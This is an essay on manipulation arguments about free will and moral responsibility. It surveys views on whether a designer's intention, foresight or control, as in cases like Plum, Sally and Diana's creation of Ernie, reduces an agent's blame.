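In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Andrei Buckareff starts from an older problem about what makes behaviour an intentional action, rather than from blame. The behaviour has to come from the person's intentions or desires, and in the right way. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows he could do it by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. His desire caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally.

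An intention can also cause a movement in the wrong way when it works through a second person's deliberate act. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides, on one occasion, to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves just as he intended. But raising it was not really something he did, because after he formed the intention, it was up to the neurophysiologist whether the arm moved.

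Buckareff finds the same pattern in Pereboom's case of direct control. Professor Plum intends to decide whether to kill Ms. White. As he begins to deliberate, the neuroscientists press a button that strengthens his selfish reasons and guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Plum started the process himself, but the neuroscientists guided it to the outcome they wanted. Buckareff concludes that Plum did not intentionally decide anything, and so was not responsible for the decision.

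Plum and the neuroscientists have different intentions, since Plum only means to settle the question, whereas Peacocke's neurophysiologist wants just what his subject wants. Buckareff argues against treating this difference as important, using the example of Maria, who intends to give money to Oxfam. Mary, a neuroscientist, makes sure that Maria gives to some famine charity or other. Their intentions differ, but Maria's intention still leads to her donation by way of Mary's intention.

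Buckareff objects to outside involvement in Plum's decisions only when it serves someone else's purposes at the expense of Plum's control. If Plum had brain damage and an implanted device carried signals across the damaged area, he would still be making his own decisions. The same would be true if a team of neuroscientists had promised to help him achieve whatever goals he had, although they would then share responsibility for the murder.

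This conclusion is stronger than Waller's but applies to fewer cases. Buckareff leaves open what to say about Ernie, and his argument doesn't cover Ernie's case. Diana acts before Ernie has any intentions, so nothing she does comes between his intention to do A and his doing it. The psychologists have likewise finished with Sally by the time she wakes up and starts to plan.

Even in Plum's case, it is doubtful that the neuroscientists' intention is what matters. Suppose a machine with no maker happened to send the same pulses into Plum's brain at the same moments. If he would then fail to guide his own deliberation, a cause with no intention behind it is enough to undermine his agency. If he would still guide it, whether he is deciding at all depends on what somebody else had in mind, even when the events in his brain are identical. Buckareff's theory allows this second result because it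 classifies a process partly by the agents whose powers are at work in it, but the result is still hard to believe.

### When the plan goes wrong

If Sally is excused because someone meant her to act as she did, then she should not be excused when she does something nobody meant her to do. De Marco and Cyr test this with three variations on her story.

In Extra Killing, Sally kills George as planned. Another neighbour, Henry, then sees her disposing of the body. Her new values make her unwilling to leave a witness, so she kills him too. The psychologists had planned only George's death and could not have foreseen Henry's.

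In Wrong Killing, the manipulators are less competent. They want Sally to murder George, and the operation gives her nearly the values they intended, but she murders Henry instead.

In Wrong Manipulee, the manipulators are competent but have the wrong address. They intend to make Hallie kill her neighbour Steve, but they operate on Sally by mistake, and Sally kills George.

De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excused Sally in the original story will excuse her for all of these killings. Waller's principle does not reduce her blame for any of the unintended ones, because nobody had an effective intention that she commit them. Barnes's condition does not reduce it either, because nobody intended her to grasp the idea of killing Henry or, in the last case, of killing George. The same cases are a problem for Marcela Herdova's argument that Ernie is unfree because he is Diana's tool.

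An obvious fix is to loosen the connection and say that a person is less responsible the more closely her act fits what the manipulator intended. Killing Henry partly fits, since Sally still kills someone. But in Wrong Manipulee, neither the killer nor the victim is the person the manipulator intended, and Sally seems just as excusable as in the original case. De Marco and Cyr also imagine manipulators who want their subject to bake a pie for a neighbour but blunder and produce a murderer. The murder does not fit their intention at all, yet it would be strange to consider Sally more responsible for that reason.

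The repair also makes Sally's responsibility depend on how broadly the manipulators framed their plan. In another version, determinism is false, so the psychologists can give Sally Chuck's values but can't guarantee what she will do. They want her to kill George, but just before she decides, she can still kill his son instead, and she does, so Waller's principle does not apply. It would have applied if they had wanted her to kill *someone* in George's household, even though they would have done the same things to her and she would have committed the same murder.

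A more promising repair is to consider the values the manipulators meant to install rather than the acts they hoped for. In Extra Killing, the psychologists deliberately made Sally ruthless, and she kills Henry out of that ruthlessness. This repair still fails when the manipulators meant to produce a baker. It also applies to ordinary parents, who seldom intend a particular act thirty years ahead but very often intend their children to have particular values. If having one's values chosen by someone else reduces responsibility, most people who were carefully brought up are less responsible than people nobody tried to teach.

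None of this refutes Waller's principle, which makes the three conditions sufficient for reduced responsibility, not necessary. Waller can accept the bypassing theorist's reason for excusing Sally for killing Henry. De Marco and Cyr think that a bypassing view handles all three variations. But if bypassing explains why Sally is excused when the plan fails, it explains equally well why she is excused when the plan succeeds, so her case no longer supports the idea that intent matters. That leaves Ernie's case to support it, since a bypassing view cannot excuse him.

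Our judgment of Ernie's responsibility does seem to depend on whether Diana's plan succeeds. Schlosser agrees with Kearns that someone with no settled view about determinism may well judge Ernie responsible if the plan fails. But her foresight and control would then have failed too, so the change in judgment can't show that her intention made the difference. A better test would add the intention and keep everything else the same.

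### John and Mary

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, approaches the question one step at a time. John and Mary use contraception because they don't want a child, but it fails, and Mary gives birth to Ernie. Their universe is deterministic. Thirty years later, Ernie meets all the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility and does A. Fischer is inclined to think that Ernie is responsible for doing A, and finds it very clear that the details of his conception don't affect whether he is.

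Fischer then varies what the parents intend. At first they just want a baby, and then they have detailed wishes about what sort of person it will be. Next, they have sex at a precise moment because they believe this will ensure that their child behaves as Ernie does thirty years later. Finally, they intend him to do A. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, which depends on facts much closer to the act. He says that if we put Diana in the parents' place, her intentions should seem just as irrelevant.

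The sequence is persuasive partly because readers still imagine John and Mary as ordinary parents. Fischer does not say why they believe that having sex at a certain moment will lead to A. If an astrologer told them so and the prediction happened to come true, hardly anyone would think their son had an excuse. Yet he has one under Waller's principle, on the weak reading of "effective intention", because his parents intended the act, did something that brought it about, and were not acting at his request. Waller can avoid this by adopting the strong reading, but then the principle no longer applies to Nelida.

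If John and Mary instead worked out the result from the laws of nature and a complete description of the universe, they would be in the same position as Diana, so readers who excuse the original Ernie would probably excuse their son too.

Fischer's second comparison is more tightly controlled. Mary goes to a fertility centre that has too few zygotes. A random-number generator selects her over another woman to receive one, and a robot with no mind or goals implants it overnight. The zygote develops into Ernie, who does A. Now suppose that Diana gets into the centre and implants the same zygote in place of the robot, with detailed intentions for Ernie's future and the knowledge to carry them out. Everything else stays the same. Fischer cannot see how this would affect whether Ernie is responsible thirty years later.

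Fischer does not claim to have proved it. A reader who starts with the robot case will probably judge the agent in Diana's case responsible too, while one who starts with Diana's case may reach the opposite verdict about both. Fischer calls this a "dialectical stalemate", since Mele's argument gives no reason to start with one case rather than the other. Schlosser objects that this concedes too much, because an opponent can then say that ordinary life is as worrying as a life designed by Diana. He thinks compatibilists would do better to insist that the two differ. Such a difference would be more useful to compatibilists, but that is not evidence that it exists.

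The parents Fischer describes show that an intention can be as precise as Diana's, and can even be fulfilled, without seeming to excuse anyone. The couple who trusted the astrologer wanted exactly what Diana wanted but, unlike her, didn't know what their child would do.

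## Foresight: does it matter that the designer knew what would follow?

Knowing that something will happen is different from meaning it to happen. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* gives the example of a terrorist who plants a bomb to damage property. She may be as sure as any murderer that someone will die, but she does not intend a death, because her plan would still succeed if everyone survived. Side effects need not be unwelcome. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, describes a company chairman who starts a programme only to make money, knowing it will also have another effect that he doesn't care about at all.

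The same distinction applies to someone who creates a person. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, retell Mele's story with a man who finds a wallet containing $100 on an empty street and decides to steal it. Suppose four goddesses, each in her own deterministic world, make identical zygotes in identical surroundings. Thirty years later, each zygote has become a man who steals the wallet. The goddesses differ only in what they knew and wanted.

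| | Intends the theft | Does not intend the theft |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresees the theft** | Diana works out which zygote will lead to the theft and makes it for that reason. | The regretful goddess wants a man who will save a drowning girl when he is twenty. She knows he will steal the wallet ten years later and wishes he wouldn't. |
| **Does not foresee the theft** | The gambler wants the theft but doesn't know which zygote would lead to it, so she picks one on a hunch. | The tinkerer, like Lenny's maker, just likes the look of the zygote. |

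The regretful goddess would be just as satisfied with her work if the man left the wallet on the ground. Her regret may make her less blameworthy than Diana, but it is hard to see why it would make her man more blameworthy than Diana's. Both men have the same thoughts when they see the wallet, and in both worlds a goddess knew what the man would do before he existed. Anyone who excuses Diana's man will probably excuse the other man too, so the excuse can't depend on someone having intended the theft. Waller's principle counts in favour of Diana's man only.

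Like the regretful goddess, the tinkerer did not intend the theft, but the goddess foresaw it and the tinkerer did not. If we excuse the goddess's man and blame the tinkerer's, foresight seems to matter. It doesn't seem to matter on its own, though, because a goddess who merely predicted Bernie's theft would have no effect on his life. According to Deery and Nahmias, both Pereboom and Mele hold that a predictor who never intervenes does not threaten free will, or at least not in the way a manipulator does.

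If a creator's foresight matters, it must be because it guides her choice of whom to create. Suppose the tinkerer works out what the zygote will do only the day after she makes it. She has both created the man and predicted his theft thirty years in advance, but it would be absurd to say that her calculation makes him less blameworthy, since it came too late to affect what she made.

The gambler lacks this guidance. Deery and Nahmias describe a similar goddess, who alters a zygote to see what will happen and is amazed when the resulting man steals a wallet thirty years later. They see no clear reason to excuse him. Diana knows what each possible zygote would lead to. If she had wanted an honest man, she would have made a different zygote and got one, whereas the gambler would have had to guess again. Diana and the gambler therefore differ partly in control, even though they want the same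 thing and make the same zygote.

### The argument from perfect prediction

Deery and Nahmias think Diana's foresight is the weak point of the manipulation argument. They reason as follows:

1. The argument needs a manipulator who can make sure that a particular act will happen. She must be able to predict with certainty what will follow from the zygote she makes, and what would follow from the alternatives.
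2. Philosophers on both sides have assumed that determinism makes such a predictor possible.
3. Determinism does not make her possible inside a world with laws like ours, because information cannot travel faster than light.
4. So Diana could not design Ernie in a world like ours, and a verdict about him tells us nothing about ordinary people in such a world, even if determinism is true there.

The assumption that determinism allows perfect prediction goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from knowing every force and the position of every object at one moment. In Deery and Nahmias's reply, you set up 5,000 dominoes so that the last will fall on a switch and light a "Happy New Year" sign exactly 500 seconds after you push the first. As you push it, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation takes 500 seconds to reach Earth and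 disables the switch just before the last domino falls. However well you understood the dominoes, you could not have known about the flare when you started, because no information about it could have reached you yet.

Diana has the same problem on a much larger scale. When she makes the zygote, anything happening up to thirty light-years away could still affect the theft. The theft's backward light cone, the region from which influences can reach it, includes many events that are outside Diana's own backward light cone when she makes the zygote. A civilisation thirty light-years away might be sending a message at that moment. If the message arrives shortly before the theft, Ernie may stay at home watching the news and never find the wallet. Smaller disturbances could also upset her plan, since brains and societies can magnify tiny differences. She could avoid the problem only by completely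 shielding Ernie's life from outside influences.

Deery and Nahmias take this point from Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), which argues that the limit involves more than ignorance. In special relativity, when two events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. There is then no objective sense in which the distant event has "already happened" and news of it just hasn't arrived. The argument against Diana requires only that she cannot get the information.

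Ismael finds a similar obstacle in Newton's physics, which has no speed limit. No collection of past events determines the future unless we add that nothing else exists that could interfere. A predictor inside the universe could collect facts forever without establishing that she had them all.

There is also a logical obstacle to prediction. Ismael describes a box that flashes red if it is told it will flash green, and green if it is told it will flash red. Even if the box is deterministic, anyone who has to reveal her prediction to it will be wrong, because the prediction helps cause what the box does. This obstacle doesn't affect Diana, because she tells Ernie nothing. Her actions do influence what he does, but they help make her prediction come true. The case against her foresight therefore rests on the physical obstacle.

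### Moving Diana to another world

Schlosser finds it "truly and utterly incredible" that Diana could control thirty years of Ernie's life through the properties of his zygote, but he doesn't object to using the story. Incompatibilists can likewise admit that Diana is physically impossible and say that she was only meant to help us think about determinism. They might put her outside the universe, where the speed of light doesn't limit what she knows. Deery and Nahmias answer that it is then unclear how she could act on anything inside it, the same objection Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised to Descartes's account of mind and body. If Diana made the whole universe, the argument is about divine foreordination and no longer about determinism alone.

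A simpler option is to give Diana's world different physical laws. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, also thinks that a physical Diana would break the light-speed limit. He adds that she would have to store a copy of everything that might affect Ernie in a much smaller space, too small to hold it. But he says this "need not be a fatal flaw" in the argument, because we can imagine people who resemble us in everything that matters to responsibility but live in a universe where special relativity is false.

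Torek's own objection is that Diana would have to know Ernie's future in microscopic detail, and what we ordinarily call knowledge relies on records that leave such detail out. He argues that if the physical link between them were close enough to count as knowledge anyway, Ernie's thinking would become part of Diana's, and there would be only one agent to blame. This second argument is doubtful, since having a complete record of someone's thoughts does not seem to be the same as thinking them.

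If we can imagine people like us in a universe without the light-speed limit, the argument from perfect prediction faces a serious objection. Suppose Bernie lives in such a universe, without a goddess. A perfect predictor could exist there, but none does, and nobody designed him. Compare him with a man in our world who has the same character and deliberates in the same way. Both steal a wallet. If determinism is true in both worlds, it is hard to see how the speed at which signals can travel could affect how much blame either man deserves.

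Deery and Nahmias suggest that a compatibilist could stipulate that it matters whether someone's decisions are open to perfect prediction and manipulation. But this would make Bernie less responsible because of a designer who could have existed but didn't. It is easier to believe that an actual designer makes a difference than that a merely possible one does.

If Ernie and Bernie deserve the same blame, the incompatibilist can extend the argument from Ernie to us in two steps. The first compares Ernie with Bernie in the universe that allows perfect prediction, and the second compares Bernie with people in our universe. The light-speed limit affects only the second comparison, which is the easier one to accept. To reject the first, a compatibilist has to explain how Ernie differs from Bernie, and the difference can't be in the physics, because both men live under the same laws.

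Deery and Nahmias also doubt that our reactions to Diana are reliable. We learned what manipulation is from real manipulators, who cannot do what she does, so we may be misapplying the idea when we excuse Ernie. McKenna has expressed a similar doubt about stories so far from ordinary life. They may be right, but if so, our reactions to Ernie cannot support the view that having a designer reduces responsibility either.

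### Manipulating people without certainty

Deery and Nahmias add, of the gambler's kind of luck, that without perfect prediction it is unclear how Diana could have a relevant intention about a theft thirty years away. If she can't form an effective intention, they say, what she does should not count as manipulation.

De Marco and Cyr disagree. People can't predict perfectly, yet they often form effective intentions, including long-term ones. They can control and manipulate other people without knowing exactly how those people will behave. A swindler might spend two years befriending a widow so that she will change her will in his favour. He can't rule out that she will die first or meet someone she likes better, but if the plan works, he has manipulated her.

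This is a good answer to the claim about intention, but Diana still can't *guarantee* the theft. Deery and Nahmias can say that readers excuse Ernie because the theft was guaranteed, and would be less willing to excuse him if Diana might have failed. They make a related point about manipulation stories in which determinism is false. In some of these, like Mele's version of Plum's case, the agent either does what the manipulator planned or loses the capacity to act. A manipulator with limited information could not restrict the outcomes in this way.

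To test whether certainty has any special importance, suppose a designer begins with a zygote that has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a man who will steal the wallet. One alteration would raise the chance to 60 per cent, and a second would raise it to 99 per cent. In a deterministic world, these figures describe how confident she can be, given what she knows. Now suppose she makes no alteration in one world, only the first in another and both in a third, and the man steals the wallet in all three.

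If only the designer's certainty excuses him, he deserves all the usual blame when she is 99 per cent sure of what he will do and none once she is 100 per cent sure. But in a deterministic world, the remaining 1 per cent may only reflect her ignorance of whether some distant civilisation has sent a message. If no message was sent, it is hard to believe that her inability to rule one out makes him blameworthy.

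A lower threshold would excuse too many people and deny credit to others. A mother may be 99 per cent sure that her daughter would return a lost wallet, partly because she raised her to be honest, but the daughter still deserves credit for returning it. Blame also can't simply decrease as the act becomes more probable. A man whose natural character makes him 99 per cent likely to steal is a habitual thief, and we don't usually think his predictability excuses him.

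It might matter how much of the probability is due to the designer. Suppose a second designer begins with a zygote that already has a 98 per cent chance of producing a thief, and one small change raises it to 99 per cent. She can be as sure of the theft as the first designer, who raised the chance from 10 per cent to 99, and she wants it just as much. But she has added one percentage point, while the first designer added eighty-nine. If we are more willing to excuse the man the first designer made, the reason must be how much his designer changed the odds, since both designers have the same foresight.

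## Control by watching, correcting and using the agent

Two designers can be equally sure that a man will steal a wallet, and equally want him to, but differ in control because only one of them did much to bring the theft about. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to control something is to be able to drive it into the states one wants it to be in. A pilot controls a plane because she can make it climb or turn as she chooses. Gravity also acts on the plane but doesn't control it, because gravity has no wishes about where the plane goes. Nature may likewise cause everything we do without controlling any of it, because it has no wishes either.

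Control can also be partial. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) points out that a drone's operator needs a button, knob or joystick for each way the drone can vary. He doesn't control any variation for which he lacks one. Similarly, a designer might control whether someone grows up obedient but not whether he likes music.

Under Dennett's definition, Ernie was controlled because Diana drove him toward an act she wanted, while Bernie was not, because nobody drove him toward any act. The definition doesn't explain why being controlled should make a person less to blame. It may also be too strict in requiring a controller to want something, since a thermostat has no desires but still brings a room back to the same temperature whenever the room cools.

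### The captor, the weak monarch and the robotic tutor

Yaffe's account of manipulation depends on this kind of correction. In his example, the captor would correct the prisoner if he strayed, but nobody would correct the unlucky child. According to De Marco and Cyr, Yaffe thinks indoctrination undermines freedom because it sets stricter limits than "neutral causal forces" do on how a person comes to respond to reasons. He has in mind realistic cases, in which human manipulators work slowly. In *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015), Garnett also starts from ordinary indoctrination and argues that what is wrong with it explains the more fanciful cases too.

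Yaffe also describes a monarch who is determined to prevent any rescue of his captive but has too little control over his servants to ensure it. Yaffe doesn't think this monarch undermines the captive's freedom. Yaffe's robotic tutor, by contrast, keeps a pupil's development on course, although it has no intentions and may be unable to form any. Yaffe's verdicts depend on who or what can correct the captive or pupil, whereas Waller's principle requires an effective intention.

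Suppose the robot tutor came together by chance, like Pereboom's machine with no maker, so that no maker's intention lies behind it. It would still correct the pupil just as reliably. Anyone who thinks this pupil is less free than the unlucky child must accept that a cause with no intentions can take away freedom in the way a captor does. If the pupil and the child seem equally free, the captor's intention probably matters.

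Yaffe's account handles some cases that were difficult for Waller because it concerns the kinds of reasons a person responds to, not one particular act. The psychologists who made Sally ruthless did not intend her to kill Henry, the neighbour who saw her with George's body, but they did intend the ruthlessness that led her to do it. De Marco and Cyr think Yaffe can therefore excuse her for both killings. They are less sure how far the excuse extends. Sally has always honked her horn obnoxiously, and Yaffe's account does not clearly settle whether she is fully responsible for doing it again on her way to buy a gun.

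### Reaching a goal despite obstacles

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, makes this kind of correction part of a general theory of responsibility. He calls the ability to reach a goal despite obstacles teleological control, and illustrates it with an example from William James. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if he meets a wall, he climbs it or finds another route.

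Usher's account differs from Fischer and Ravizza's. Suppose a driver turns right at a junction, and a steering fault would have stopped her from turning left. For Fischer and Ravizza, her control depends partly on whether the process that led her to turn right could have responded to a good enough reason to do something else. Usher asks whether she could still have completed the right turn if something had been lying in the road.

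He explains the ability with the idea of an attractor, a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. In his computer simulation, a predator repeatedly turns toward the current position of slower prey. The prey took a different path in each of twenty runs, but the distance between predator and prey always shrank to zero. A person can do something similar by making a plan and revising it when things go wrong.

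Usher measures control over an outcome by how often it would still occur if the circumstances were slightly different. Someone who shoots a man in the heart has more control over his death than someone who lets him escape through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies. Usher thinks the shooter is also more responsible. He assigns responsibility by tracing the outcome back to the earliest source that reliably leads to it. Ordinarily that source is the agent's own state of mind, because her character came from countless genes and accidents, and small changes in them could have made her a different person. When someone has manipulated her, the source is the manipulator.

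The agent's responsibility then depends on the difference between her control over the outcome and the manipulator's control over her goals. In Usher's version of Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists steadily add a little weight to Professor Plum's selfish reasons. They could have made him selfish in many different circumstances, so he is less responsible for killing Ms. White. If Plum's selfishness comes from strict training, he is less responsible the more effective the training was. The ordinary Plum's responsibility is not reduced, even if a friend advised him to kill her, because a single piece of advice doesn't reliably control what he intends. This result is more plausible than that of Waller's principle, which lessened Carl's blame for accepting a friend's suggestion of a Snickers bar.

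Usher's subtraction is harder to accept. Plum has control over White's death and the neuroscientists have control over Plum's goals, so it isn't clear how to subtract one from the other. Suppose the neuroscientists treat two Plums identically, but one is a much better shot. Usher's formula makes that Plum more responsible. Usher accepts that skill increases responsibility in ordinary cases, but it seems odd that better aim could restore responsibility that a manipulator has taken away.

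### Six marks of a tool

A more familiar comparison for a controlled person is a puppet. De Marco and Cyr mention that Lycan describes manipulated agents this way, and that Ismael calls such an agent "merely a puppet, an extension, or an automaton". The comparison suits the version of Plum whom neuroscientists direct from moment to moment, but it suits Ernie less well because Diana does nothing to him after his conception.

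Marcela Herdova, in *The importance of being Ernie* (2021), compares Ernie to a tool that Diana uses solely for her own purposes. This is a better comparison, since some tools work without anyone holding them. A mousetrap can go off long after the person who set it has left the house. De Marco and Cyr set out Herdova's six typical marks of one person's being another's tool:

1. The user intentionally makes sure that the other person acts in certain ways, secretly and without his consent, and does more than merely let it happen.
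2. The user has a stake in his acting in those ways.
3. He would not have acted in those ways or had the same psychology, and might not even have existed, if the user had not intentionally brought this about.
4. If the user had wanted him to do or think something else, he would have done so.
5. The user bypasses his reason, arranges circumstances in which reason recommends only one option, or gives him exactly the powers of reasoning that suit the user's ends.
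6. The influence runs one way. He does not make the user behave as she does, shape her psychology or allow her to do what she does.

Herdova thinks that when enough of the marks on the list are present, they greatly reduce or remove a person's freedom or responsibility. She does not claim that the list is complete, that a tool must have every mark, or that any one mark is enough.

De Marco and Cyr agree that Ernie has all six marks. Diana secretly ensures that he does A, as she wants, and he would not exist without her. She gives him powers of reasoning that will lead him to A, rather than bypassing his reason. He has no influence over her. The fourth mark is the least certain because, if Diana had wanted a different act, she might have made a zygote so different that it would have grown into someone else.

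It is also unclear how much Diana's purposes matter. Suppose she creates exactly the same zygote, but wants Ernie to do A only because it will make him happy. She is no longer using him solely for her own purposes, but she has as much control over him as before. If her kinder motive makes him more responsible, his blame depends on how kindly she felt toward him. If it doesn't, comparing him to a tool seems to add little to the claim that Diana controls him.

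De Marco and Cyr object that Herdova's marks give strange results in other cases. When Sally kills Henry, at most two of them apply. The psychologists could perhaps have made her do something else, and she has no influence over them. But Black could also have made Jones do something other than shoot Smith, and Jones had no influence over Black. So either these two marks should reduce Jones's responsibility as well as Sally's, or Herdova's list fails to explain why Sally is less responsible for killing Henry.

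By their count, Carl the snacker has every mark except the third, since he might have snacked without the manipulator. That would make him a better example of a tool than Sally is when her manipulators' plans go wrong. But this count is too high. Carl usually resists the manipulator's messages, so the manipulator hardly ensures that he snacks, and probably couldn't make him do something else instead.

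### When the manipulator dies, or never acts

De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if he watches his victim after first interfering with her, is ready to interfere again if she strays, and could do so fairly reliably. Yaffe's captor is online. De Marco and Cyr then consider manipulators who die straight after interfering. If the psychologists die before Sally wakes up, or Diana dies as soon as she has made Ernie's zygote, nobody is left to correct Sally or Ernie. Yet people who excused them in the original cases will probably still excuse them.

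The objection is less damaging in Yaffe's own cases. If the captor dies after his prisoner has grown up, he was still ready for years to correct any change in the prisoner's outlook. If he dies in the first week and the conditioning somehow continues, nobody will correct the prisoner, who is then in the same position as the unlucky child, so it would be reasonable to judge the two children alike. But this doesn't help Yaffe to excuse Sally or Ernie, because nobody needed to guide the growth of Sally's new values, and Diana finished her work before Ernie had any values.

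De Marco and Cyr bring the same objection against Usher, who says that online manipulators undermine responsibility. His partial answer is that programming can reduce a person's responsibility if it reliably biases the person's values. Even if the programmers died immediately afterwards, their bias would still make the person selfish in many different circumstances. This answer doesn't excuse the original Ernie, but Usher holds Ernie responsible anyway.

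Frankfurt's story creates the opposite difficulty, because Black was watching and ready to intervene but never did. De Marco and Cyr propose requiring an actual intervention, which preserves the judgment that Jones is to blame but makes the prisoner's case more puzzling. Suppose the prisoner never strays, so the captor never has to correct him. The captor confined and conditioned him, but misfortune did the same to the unlucky child. The only remaining difference is that the captor was ready to correct the prisoner, and Black's readiness to intervene did not make Jones less responsible.

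Yaffe could reply that Black limited what Jones could do on one occasion, whereas the captor limited what sort of person the prisoner could become. Suppose, though, that Black secretly watches Jones throughout an ordinary childhood, ready to correct any sign of gentleness. Jones never shows any, grows up ruthless without any help, and later shoots Smith. Black limited the sort of person Jones could become, but it is hard to see why that would lessen Jones's blame. Yaffe could say that a watcher's readiness to correct someone matters only if the watcher also shaped that person's character, but he would then need to explain why the combination matters.

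### Planning instead of correcting

A manipulator with enough foresight may not need to make corrections later. De Marco and Cyr suggest that Yaffe could extend his account to cover such a manipulator. Diana considers what might lead Ernie away from A and chooses a zygote that will avoid it. She has done her tracking in advance, so it makes no difference if she dies immediately afterwards. The psychologists could likewise foresee what Sally would do and correct any mistake during the operation.

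Usher denies that Diana's foresight gives her this kind of control. If it rained unexpectedly on the day Ernie was due to steal a wallet, she could not make sure he stole it, because she predicted only what would happen in the actual circumstances. A captor who is still watching can respond to events he didn't predict.

The strength of this objection depends on how the rain came about. In a deterministic world, a dry day could have been rainy only if the past had been different or a law of nature had failed. If the past had been different, Diana could have known about the rain before she made the zygote and chosen another. If a law had failed after she finished, the rain would have ruined her plan. Usher imagines a change that comes too late for Diana to plan for, while defenders of the extended account imagine one she could have foreseen.

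Even if planning can replace correction, the excuse still depends on the manipulator's competence. The novice surgeon who turned Nelida into a killer could not foresee the operation's result and lacked the skill to correct it. Yaffe's extended account therefore gives Nelida no excuse, just as his original account does not treat the weak monarch's captive as less free. Readers who excuse Sally will probably find this hard to accept.

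De Marco and Cyr illustrate another drawback with a man called Mac, who has a machine that can replace people's values by radio. He is driving to his next target when he hits a rumble strip, and his coffee cup falls on the button. The signal reaches Claudia, a gentle woman asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour Pablo. In another version, the same things happen, but Claudia was Mac's target all along. He sees on his phone that the machine has sent its signal, and when he learns that it reached her, he sits back and waits. If it had missed her, he would have driven to her house and used the machine there.

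De Marco and Cyr suspect that Yaffe's account would excuse Claudia only in the second version, where Mac was ready to make sure her values changed. That difference is hard to believe, since the same accident sends the same signal in both versions. Yaffe could avoid it by requiring the manipulator to intervene intentionally, which Mac does in neither version. Claudia would then have no excuse in either version. The robotic tutor would also no longer undermine anyone's freedom, because it can't do anything intentionally.

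## Control as the strength of a causal link

A captor who keeps correcting his prisoner and a goddess who plans for every obstacle would each still have got the desired result if circumstances had been somewhat different. In 2017, Deery and Nahmias used this idea to define the source of an act. They used a theory of causation from the philosophy of science to ask whether an act comes mainly from the person who performs it or from an earlier cause.

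### What makes something a cause

Judea Pearl in computer science and James Woodward in philosophy developed the theory, known as interventionism. Tierney and Glick summarise it in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* as the view that one variable causes another if and only if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention changes the first variable without changing its usual causes or the surrounding conditions. A barometer's reading falls before it rains, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the reading doesn't cause the rain.

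Suppose Ernie steals a wallet. If we change his decision to steal and leave everything else alone, the theft disappears, so his decision caused it. But Diana's choice of zygote passes the same test, and so does the chance event that produced Bernie's zygote. Almost every act has many causes in this sense. Deery and Nahmias pick out one of them as the source by comparing how strongly each is linked to the act.

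The strength of a link has two parts, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability. Reliability is how well changes in the cause predict changes in the effect. De Marco and Cyr give the example of a world-class darts player who aims for the triple twenty and hits it. If she had aimed for the bullseye, she would have hit that instead, whereas knowing a beginner's target does little to help us predict where the dart will land. A link can also be reliable only within a limited range. For example, a spring pulls back harder the further we stretch it, but only up to a point.

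Stability is how well the link holds when circumstances change, and Usher measures control the same way. A shot through the heart has a more stable link to a man's death than a shot in the leg, because a nearby doctor could save him from the leg wound.

### The source of a theft

Suppose we want to know whether X or W is the source of Y. According to Deery and Nahmias, X has the stronger link if:

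1. with the background conditions held fixed, the link predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other link does under interventions on W; and
2. the link between X and Y predicts Y across a wider range of changes in the background conditions.

The causal source of an event is the earlier factor with the strongest link to it. Deery and Nahmias add to the usual compatibilist conditions the requirement that the source of a responsible person's act lie in her own decision-making capacities. They don't settle whether someone who fails this requirement has no responsibility or just less than usual.

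To show that Ernie fails it, they imagine that he has just decided to steal the wallet when he gets a text message from his sister, who has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. When he made the decision, he could not allow for a message that hadn't arrived. Diana would have foreseen the message and designed him differently. In Torek's retelling, she makes sure he turned off his phone earlier in the day. If she had wanted a different act, she would have made a different zygote, so her decision is the source of the theft.

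The message would have distracted Bernie too, but no earlier factor is more strongly linked to his theft than his own decision, so he is the source of his act. The event that formed his zygote helped cause the theft, but it would not still have led to a theft if circumstances had changed.

In an invented example, each man decides to steal a wallet, and there are ten possible sets of circumstances. He carries out his decision in seven of them. In the other three, he leaves the wallet because a police officer appears, the owner comes back or the sister's message arrives. Diana's choice leads to the theft in all ten because she compensates for each obstacle. Bernie's father once wished for a son who would pocket anything he found, but this wish leads to the theft in only two.

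| | Earlier influence | The man's own decision | Causal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ernie** | Diana's choice: 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | Diana's choice |
| **Bernie** | His father's wish: 2 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | Bernie's decision |

Both men's decisions score seven, so Ernie is no worse than Bernie at carrying out what he decides. Ernie is not the source only because Diana scores higher. Bernie would still have been the source of his theft if his father had scored six, but not if his father had scored eight. Deery and Nahmias say that two agents who tie may share responsibility equally.

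The scores also depend on which circumstances we list. Adding several kinds of bad weather that wouldn't stop a thief would bring Ernie's score closer to Diana's. Tierney and Glick notice a similar problem with reliability, because the number of decisions a person could make depends on how finely we describe those decisions.

If Usher's objection about unexpected rain were right, Diana would not score ten out of ten. Tierney and Glick reply that Usher has confused a change in circumstances with an intervention on the cause. To test stability, we imagine a world in which it rains, and in that world Diana would have planned for rain.

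Deery and Nahmias accept that Ernie's decision and Diana's are equal on reliability, so in the example they use stability alone to decide which causal link is stronger. Taken strictly, their definition makes neither link stronger, because it requires the stronger link to be both more reliable and more stable.

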